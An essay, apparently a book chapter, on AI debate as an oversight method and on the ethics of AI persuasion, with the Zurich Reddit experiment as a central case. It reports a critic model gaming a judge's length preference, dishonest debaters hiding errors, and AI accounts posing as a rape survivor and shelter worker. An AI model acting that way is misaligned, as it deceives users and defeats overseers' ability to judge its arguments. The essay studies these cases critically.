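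This only worked with a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without one, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer objections, and it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated mistakes properly.

### A flaw that costs too much to find

In the prime-counting game, Bob could always tell which of Alice's figures was wrong. Now suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two enormous primes. Mathematicians have quick tests that show a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so Bob knows she is wrong. But the judge doesn't understand those tests and wants to see a factor.

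Alice says there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. At least one of these statements is false, but Bob can't tell which without finding a factor, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, but she can make her argument without knowing. If Bob guesses each time she splits the range, the chance that the remaining range still contains a factor after ten rounds is about one in a thousand.

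This is called an obfuscated argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that they had run into the problem with human debaters and judges and had no solution. A dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Bob can truthfully say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't rely on Bob's claim alone.

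Theorists have since designed games that make the honest side's job easier. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes some in which the side with the right answer can expect to do better even with limited computing time. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument written out in steps that a person could check may be far too long for any model to produce. The models then have to break it into parts without writing it all out, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

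*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with this by having Bob estimate the probability that each part of Alice's claim is true, so he no longer has to find the false part. Alice then has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. Suppose she breaks her claim into 100 parts, one of them is false and she doesn't know which. Bob can give each part a probability of 99%, and she can't tell which estimate to attack. If the parts are independent, the probability that all 100 are true is only about 37%, so the judge shouldn't accept her conclusion even though nobody has found the mistake.

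The guarantee holds only if the conclusion doesn't depend on very small errors in the probabilities. A long proof may fail this requirement, since one wrong step can invalidate it. The result is also a theorem about ideal players, so it can't show how well real people would judge such a debate.

### Models that discuss in order to agree

Other researchers use the word "debate" for a more cooperative process. In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. There was no separate judge, and every copy worked towards the right answer. The process improved answers to mathematical and factual questions.

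Much of that improvement may come from having several answers to choose from. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compared such discussions with a majority vote in which the models never communicate. A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, averaged 72.1% on seven sets of questions when it answered once, and 76.9% when several copies voted. For a second model, voting raised the average from 62.0% to 72.4%. Voting accounted for most of the gain that other researchers had credited to discussion. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 study that reached a similar conclusion for reasoning tasks when both methods used the same number of answers.

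However, when models disagree, a vote can suppress a minority with the right answer, as *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out. A vote also can't produce an answer that nobody started with, as many of the online groups did on the selection task. So a discussion could in principle beat a vote, but only if the better argument tends to win.

### Whether copies of one model can disagree usefully

In Mercier's account, discussion helps people who disagree but share an interest in the truth. Copies of one model that are all trying to answer correctly have that shared interest, but they may not really disagree, because they tend to make the same mistakes and accept the same bad arguments. Two copies that have to argue opposite sides before a judge do disagree, but each is only trying to win, so the interest in the truth has to come from the judge.

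*Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, tests Mercier and Sperber's theory on language models. Four different models answered 100 questions about common misconceptions, then criticised each other's answers and revised their own over four rounds. The group's accuracy improved, but not when the models received irrelevant text instead of criticism or when each revised its answers alone. Groups of four identical models, tested on 50 questions, didn't improve at any model size, and some got slightly worse.

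The theory predicts this, but part of it has a simpler explanation. A weak model in a mixed group can improve by copying a stronger one, without judging any arguments, while a group of identical models has no stronger model to copy. Pecher also checked ten questions by hand and found that criticism supporting the right answer tended to come before right answers. But that is a small sample, and an easy question would produce both good criticism and right answers. Pecher concludes that the benefit of arguing in groups is probably universal and not a quirk of human evolution, but this goes well beyond the evidence.

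Carro and colleagues provide stronger evidence that mixing models matters. They had panels of models watch a debate as judges and then discuss the answer. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. In panels of seven judges that mixed models from different companies, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of the identical panels fell slightly.

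So the identical judges were mostly conforming to the majority, and right answers did worse than wrong ones. But the researchers created the disagreement by instructing some judges to hold true beliefs about the subject and others to hold false ones, and the judges with false beliefs may have stuck to their instructions more rigidly. The mixed panels also had different invented personalities, which may explain some of their advantage.

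Requiring panels of three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels in which the majority had been right abandoned the correct answer during discussion.

### AI as a mediator between people

An AI system can also help people who disagree, without taking a side itself. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafted statements that the whole group might support, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the top-ranked statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

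This system looks for statements that people will endorse, and it doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group shares a false belief, the system may give them a clear and agreeable statement of that belief. On a question of values, such as the voting age, broad agreement may be what the group wants. On a factual question, a tester would also need to measure whether members had moved towards the truth.

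Putting models into a discussion as advocates may improve people's accuracy less. Carro and colleagues had individual people read a debate and then discuss it with two models, each assigned to one side. The people's accuracy was 54.3% before the discussion and 57.1% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Setting up an exchange

The woman with two cars could set up a small debate by giving the dealer's recommendation to another system and asking what, if anything, is wrong with it. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that one good critique would give her most of the benefit. The critic should come from a different company if possible. It should also be free to agree, because a critic that has to object will find some fault even if the recommendation is sound, and she would then have to work out whether the objection matters.

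Assigning sides makes more sense when there is reason to suspect that both systems would favour the same answer, or when a tester wants to compare how well a system argues for true and false claims. Both sides should have the same word limit. If the judge is a model, a tester can run every debate twice, reversing the order of the speakers the second time, as Khan and colleagues did, and count the debate as undecided if the verdict changes.

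The choice of judge depends on what the judge can check. Khan and colleagues' judges could rely on the verified quotations, and the woman can redo the fuel sums and look up the mileages. In the detective stories, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. If the judge can't check anything, the verdict depends on which side sounds better. Before relying on a model as the judge, a developer can test both it and the critic on problems with known answers. If the critic isn't clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, a debate probably isn't worth running.

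A judge's confidence also gives some indication of whether their answer is right. In a study by Carro and colleagues, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. But only about a quarter of the judges were that confident, so relying on confidence helps only someone who can leave the remaining questions undecided or pass them to an expert.

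With several judges, voting is a better default than discussion when the answers are short and the judges reached them separately. It takes little effort, and nobody can be talked out of a right answer. Carro and colleagues got their best accuracy with human judges, 65.3%, by combining their separate verdicts after a debate and giving more weight to confident ones, although they calculated this afterwards from data they had collected for other purposes. When people discussed the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62%. Discussion is worth trying when the judges are different enough to make different mistakes and can check each other's reasons, or when possibly none of them has the right answer yet. They can still vote separately after the discussion and need not agree.

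## Judging when persuasion by reasons is still wrong, and setting rules for AI systems

A second system can help the woman with two cars find out whether the dealer's argument is sound. But a persuader can wrong someone even with sound arguments, and Mitchell and Douglas defined rational persuasion partly to show this. They claim only that rational persuasion can be wrong in some respect, so it may still be justified overall.

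They start from coercion, manipulation and other kinds of influence that people usually condemn, and identify five features that make them wrong. Persuasion by reasons can have each of these features.

- *It interferes with the listener's ability to decide for herself.* McKenna takes a case from the philosopher George Tsai, in which Peter bombards his daughter Claire with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. The arguments may be good, but pressure from her father makes it harder for her to weigh the options herself.
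- *It leads the listener into a mistake.* Daphne knows that the corner shop is closed today but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him, truthfully, that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window lists this hour, and that nobody has mentioned a closure.
- *It treats the listener as less than an equal.* A politician tells voters in a town short of work about his plans for jobs, but not about his support for gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian group about that support, but not about his planned cuts to AIDS research. He chooses what each audience hears by what will win its votes.
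- *It does harm.* Bertha, who is unexpectedly pregnant, accepts someone's well-reasoned case for one option before she has thought the matter through. She realises too late that she would have chosen the other.
- *The persuader lacks the standing to persuade.* The person who advised Bertha was an acquaintance, and Bertha hadn't asked. A close friend might have been entitled to speak up.

The shop case is the most convincing, because Daphne wants Charles to believe something false, which is also what makes lying wrong. The politician's case is more debatable. Claudia Mills, who invented it, thinks he does nothing wrong, since nobody can cover every policy in one speech. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he isn't leaving things out to save time.

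Standing matters most when an AI system raises a subject unasked. The woman asked about her cars, so the system is like an adviser she has consulted. The assistant that spent eight weeks slipping in arguments about basic income had not been asked about it.

### Whether the online setting is to blame

Mitchell and Douglas argue that these wrongs are more common and more serious online. The internet holds a vast amount of material, reaches most people, works fast, lets persuaders choose their audience precisely and makes people less inhibited. Someone who wants to deny that humans are changing the climate can quickly collect enough weak evidence to impress a non-expert. Even if this evidence convinces only a small share of readers, that may be a lot of people.

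Weak evidence can also cancel out strong evidence. Mitchell and Douglas cite a 2017 experiment in which some people read that 97% of climate experts believe in human-caused climate change. Others read the same figure but also saw a petition against that view signed by 31,000 supposed scientists. The petition eliminated the figure's effect on how much people thought experts agreed.

Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, accepts their conclusion but attributes the harm to an online environment that encourages people to trust their own reasoning on subjects where they lack the skills. Suppose you look online for a healthier diet and find two camps that disagree about which blood test best predicts health. Both cite real studies. You can't judge between them, so you may side with whichever you happened to read first, and then change how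 you eat for years. It would be better to stay undecided and ask your doctor.

That is good advice about diets, because a doctor knows both the science and the patient. It helps Bertha much less, since nobody is an expert on whether she should have a child. Daphne could also mislead Charles in the street, so the online setting can't be the only thing that makes such persuasion wrong, though it helps explain why the persuasion succeeds so often.

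### True reasons with the contrary evidence left out

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) considers a persuader who believes that her conclusion is true, whereas Daphne knows that hers is false. Anna, who strongly supports abortion rights, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that he would probably count against her view, but she deliberately doesn't mention them because she thinks they would mislead him.

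Breakey defines rational manipulation by five conditions: Anna is trying to persuade Bob, she sincerely believes her conclusion, she knows of true evidence that he might count against it, she leaves that evidence out because he might, and he has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Breakey thinks the tactic is wrong because Bob hasn't agreed to it, and it works only while he doesn't know about it. Anna has also put her judgement in place of his on a question he is entitled to decide for himself. The tactic could backfire too, because Bob may drop his new belief when he comes across the missing facts, and then stop trusting Anna. McKenna makes a similar point about scientists who hide uncertainty from the public to get a true message across. If people find out, it confirms their suspicion that scientists say whatever suits them.

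Leaving things out is often harmless. Anna may have time for only her best arguments, and jurors know that lawyers present one side. Cases are harder to judge when expectations are unclear, as when your best friend sells cars and you need one, or when the woman uses the dealer's system. She can allow for the fact that it promotes his stock if it discloses this in its first message, but if it introduces itself as a car adviser, she may think she is getting all the relevant facts. The system may fall outside Breakey's definition, because it may have no sincere view about which car she should replace. But Breakey doesn't claim that everything outside the definition is acceptable, and arguing without regard for which conclusion is true seems worse than Anna's misplaced confidence.

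Anna might answer that it is important for Bob to believe the truth. Breakey accepts this justification only in rare emergencies, partly because people who are sure enough to manage someone else's evidence are often wrong themselves.

Withholding facts is more serious when AI systems do it because of their scale. Anna withholds facts from one person, but by adding one sentence to its AI system's instructions, a company can withhold them from everyone who asks the system about the subject. This supports McKenna's worry that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments". Breakey describes how a state that sets out to suppress false claims might gradually start suppressing true ones that it thinks people will misunderstand, and then true ones that are politically inconvenient. An AI company could do the same, even if it didn't begin with a plan to censor anyone. Users could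 protect themselves by asking a rival company's system, but only if the rival hadn't left out the same facts.

### The case for persuading people

Avoiding persuasion by reasons may not be the safer choice for an AI system, despite the many ways such persuasion can go wrong. Galley (2026) argues in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that holding back can also be disrespectful. In Galley's example, David, a professor travelling to lecture on vaccine misinformation, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. He has the evidence ready but says nothing because he decides she is too irrational to weigh it. Galley considers this paternalistic because David gives his students arguments, thinking they can respond to them, but denies Rebecca the same respect. Galley concludes that people have a moral obligation, which other considerations can outweigh, not to give up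 on persuading someone merely because they distrust that person's ability to reason.

Galley also replies to Tsai that the problem between Peter and Claire comes from things other than the reasons, such as the pressure Peter puts on her. In Galley's view, persuasion becomes objectionable when the persuader leaves no room to argue back, for example by saying "stop arguing and just think about what I've said".

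The conspiracy dialogues support Galley on one point, since a developer who assumed that believers wouldn't respond to evidence would have withheld it from people who did. But the respect Galley describes has to be mutual. David would have to listen to Rebecca and might learn something from her. A system that can't revise its position, or that gives in to anyone who sounds annoyed, doesn't offer her that kind of exchange, however good its arguments are.

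### The Reddit experiment

The best-known dispute about AI persuasion concerns r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its writer a "delta".

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. Their unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions. One gave the models only the post. Another added the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The third used a model trained on past replies that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and a judge model picked one through a knockout tournament. The account waited at least ten minutes before posting it, to avoid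 seeming suspiciously fast.

| Source of the reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the poster | 18% |
| AI with only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on successful replies | 9% |
| Human members | 3% |

The researchers reported that the profiled version did better than 99% of regular members. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the human figure covers every direct reply, including careless ones, while each AI reply had been chosen over 15 others. The researchers also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone had deleted them, possibly because of how the discussion went. Users can also award a delta for a small change of view. Even so, a gap this large probably means the replies were unusually persuasive. The profiles added about one percentage point, which could easily be chance, so the researchers intruded on people's privacy for almost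 no gain.

The accounts also invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes three that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release them. In 42.9%, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, nationality or experience. About three quarters of the comments appealed to outside sources, and nearly two thirds to personal experience.

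Jaidka and Ahmed also found triggers for cognitive biases in many comments, but that finding is harder to interpret. In one comment, the account claimed to have met construction workers who explain social issues better than political analysts do. Jaidka and Ahmed coded this as exploiting people's tendency to generalise from vivid examples. A person could fairly offer such a memory as an illustration, so the more basic problem is that the AI had never met a construction worker.

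### Objections and the researchers' defence

The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports that the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments but defended the study. They argued that people on the forum had asked for arguments against their views, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that a researcher had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights important, but it gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

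Critics objected that nobody had consented. The forum depends on members trusting that they are talking to people, and Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether they still would. Swissinfo quotes Dominique Sprumont, head of a cantonal ethics commission, making a similar point about breaking the rules on which a community builds its trust. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the moderators also complained that the researchers had added personalisation without a further ethics review.

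404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. It also reports that the researchers falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent. The researchers later decided not to publish.

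The first part of the defence is somewhat convincing, because people who ask for counterarguments invite strangers to offer them. The second explains why the accounts didn't admit to being AI, but not why one of them posed as a rape survivor. Since somebody read every comment before posting it, the team could have removed the invented identities and still run the study. As an alternative, the moderators pointed to OpenAI's tests of its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, although that method can't show whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

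### Which conditions the experiment broke

The accounts met Mitchell and Douglas's first condition whenever a poster changed their mind. Their invented identities violated the second, because a false claim is not a reason. "I work at a shelter, and I've seen this happen" is testimony, so it counts as a reason only if the speaker was there.

We can't tell how often the third condition held, because a delta shows only that something in the reply worked, and the published results don't separate comments with invented identities from the rest. The fourth condition requires an intention to persuade by giving reasons. The researchers wanted to change minds and chose replies based on how persuasive another model rated them, which is close to Klenk's description of a manipulator who uses whatever works.

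But many of the comments claimed no identity. If such a comment changed the poster's mind using only true and relevant facts, it could meet the first three conditions and perhaps the fourth. None of the conditions requires persuaders to reveal who or what they are. The objection to those comments therefore has to come from Mitchell and Douglas's other list: the accounts misled people about whom they were talking to, and treated them as experimental subjects when they had come for a discussion between equals.

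### What the rules allow

Some rules for AI systems target the method of persuasion, others the person it is aimed at, and others the harm it does. A request for a one-sided essay, such as one on why a city should ban cars, illustrates the differences.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, focuses on how Claude persuades. Claude should influence people by legitimate means such as evidence and argument. It should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and should not "exploit psychological weaknesses". Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, which is much the same as Breakey's objection to Anna. The constitution allows the essay because its honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, and an essay written to order isn't one. On contested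 political questions, Claude should give balanced information by default but be willing to make the best case for a view it doesn't hold.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes arranging it around five values. Faithfulness to what people intend is the foundation, and the others are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Because OpenAI normally treats a person's instructions as the best evidence of what they want, someone who asks for a one-sided essay should usually get one. A 2025 version was more specific, allowing political persuasion for a general audience but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. That would have ruled out using profiles like the ones in Zurich's experiment to manipulate people.

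Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is law, but it covers much less. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. An essay doesn't break these rules merely by being one-sided. Even an account posing as a trauma counsellor wouldn't break the first ban unless its deception caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. That threshold is sensible for heavy fines, but it means that complying with the law is no evidence that a system persuades people rationally.

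All three would therefore usually permit the essay. That seems right for the person who asked, because she knows it gives only one side. But if she posts it on a forum as her own considered opinion, her readers won't know it is one-sided, and rules about how a model treats its user do little to protect them.

### When nobody asks for persuasion

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined what models do when someone just wants information or advice. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations into opening questions. Models then played both the user and the assistant in 6,000 simulated conversations, only some of which included instructions to persuade. Another model labelled the persuasive techniques in the assistant's replies.

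Without any instruction to persuade, the models used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human answers to the same posts. The models' rate is less alarming than it looks because the most common technique, found in 68.9% of their replies, was "logical appeal", which means giving reasons. It was most common, at 82%, in replies to people who had asked for a simple explanation of something, which would hardly count as persuasion under most definitions.

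About a third of the replies in the audit framed the subject in a particular way. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% offered encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. People relied more than the models did on negative emotion and personal stories, and only people made threats. So without prompting, the models mostly argued as rational persuasion requires. But the audit didn't test whether the reasons were true or whether anyone changed their mind. In a hypothetical example from Poungpeth and colleagues, a depressed student asks for help with assignments, and the model replies that 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. If that comforts the student, a false figure would probably work just as well.

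### Systems that question the user

Some researchers would rather have a system that tests the user's reasoning than one that supplies conclusions. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) call for language models that behave reasonably even if they are "stochastic parrots", which repeat likely sequences of words without understanding them. Such models would make relevant points, give evidence for their claims and keep the discussion open. The paper bases these standards on the pragma-dialectical rules for a critical discussion.

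Musi and colleagues give the example of a child who asks how to persuade their parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT advised the child to show that they needed it, show responsibility and pick the right moment. It didn't ask how old the child was or why they wanted the phone. Musi and colleagues then told several models to play four parrots, which question the user's starting points, attack their arguments, offer alternatives and point out fallacies, respectively. When the child explained that all their friends had new phones, Claude's fallacy-spotting parrot called this an appeal to popularity and asked what a newer phone would do for their education or safety.

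This would make it harder for a system to give people conclusions they haven't thought about. But Musi and colleagues offer only a few sample conversations and don't test whether people reason better afterwards. Questions can also steer people. By asking about education and safety, the parrot tells the child which reasons will work on parents, much as the original plan did. Most people who ask which train to catch don't want a discussion either. The design makes most sense for decisions that are the user's to make, such as Bertha's, where a ready-made answer from a stranger would be least welcome.

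### A checklist for developers and deployers

Each of these measures would make it easier for people to judge an AI system's arguments, and each has a cost.

- *Disclosure.* Tell users that they are talking to an AI, whose it is and what it has been told to promote. People can then allow for a one-sided case, and the EU's AI Act separately requires disclosure of the AI itself unless it is obvious. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that we can ask a human persuader what they want, but we don't know why a program is saying what it says. The cost is that a label may do less than people expect, and may even lead some listeners to argue back less.
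- *Balance.* Have the system mention the strongest evidence against its conclusion, especially evidence that this user would want to know about. That prevents the kind of manipulation Breakey describes. But equal space for both sides would mislead people about a question like climate change, where the evidence is lopsided, and someone who asked for practice in debating wants only one side.
- *Sources.* Link each important claim to its origin, and point out when several claims share one. Users can then check the facts that matter most to them. The risk is that citations impress people who never open them. The Reddit accounts cited outside authorities in most of their comments.
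- *Length.* Set a limit, so that users receive no more claims than they can consider. Limits on length and speed removed the AI's lead over expert debaters, so they may also reduce persuasion by sheer volume. But a short reply may leave out the qualification that matters or the steps that would let someone check the reasoning.
- *Room to reply.* Invite objections, answer them and withdraw claims that fail. In Galley's view, a persuader who leaves no room for this fails to show the listener respect in return. It needn't make the system much more persuasive: Argyle and colleagues found little difference between an interactive conversation and a single generic message, although other experiments have found a larger one. It takes up the user's time, and it works only if the system can tell a good objection from a bad one.
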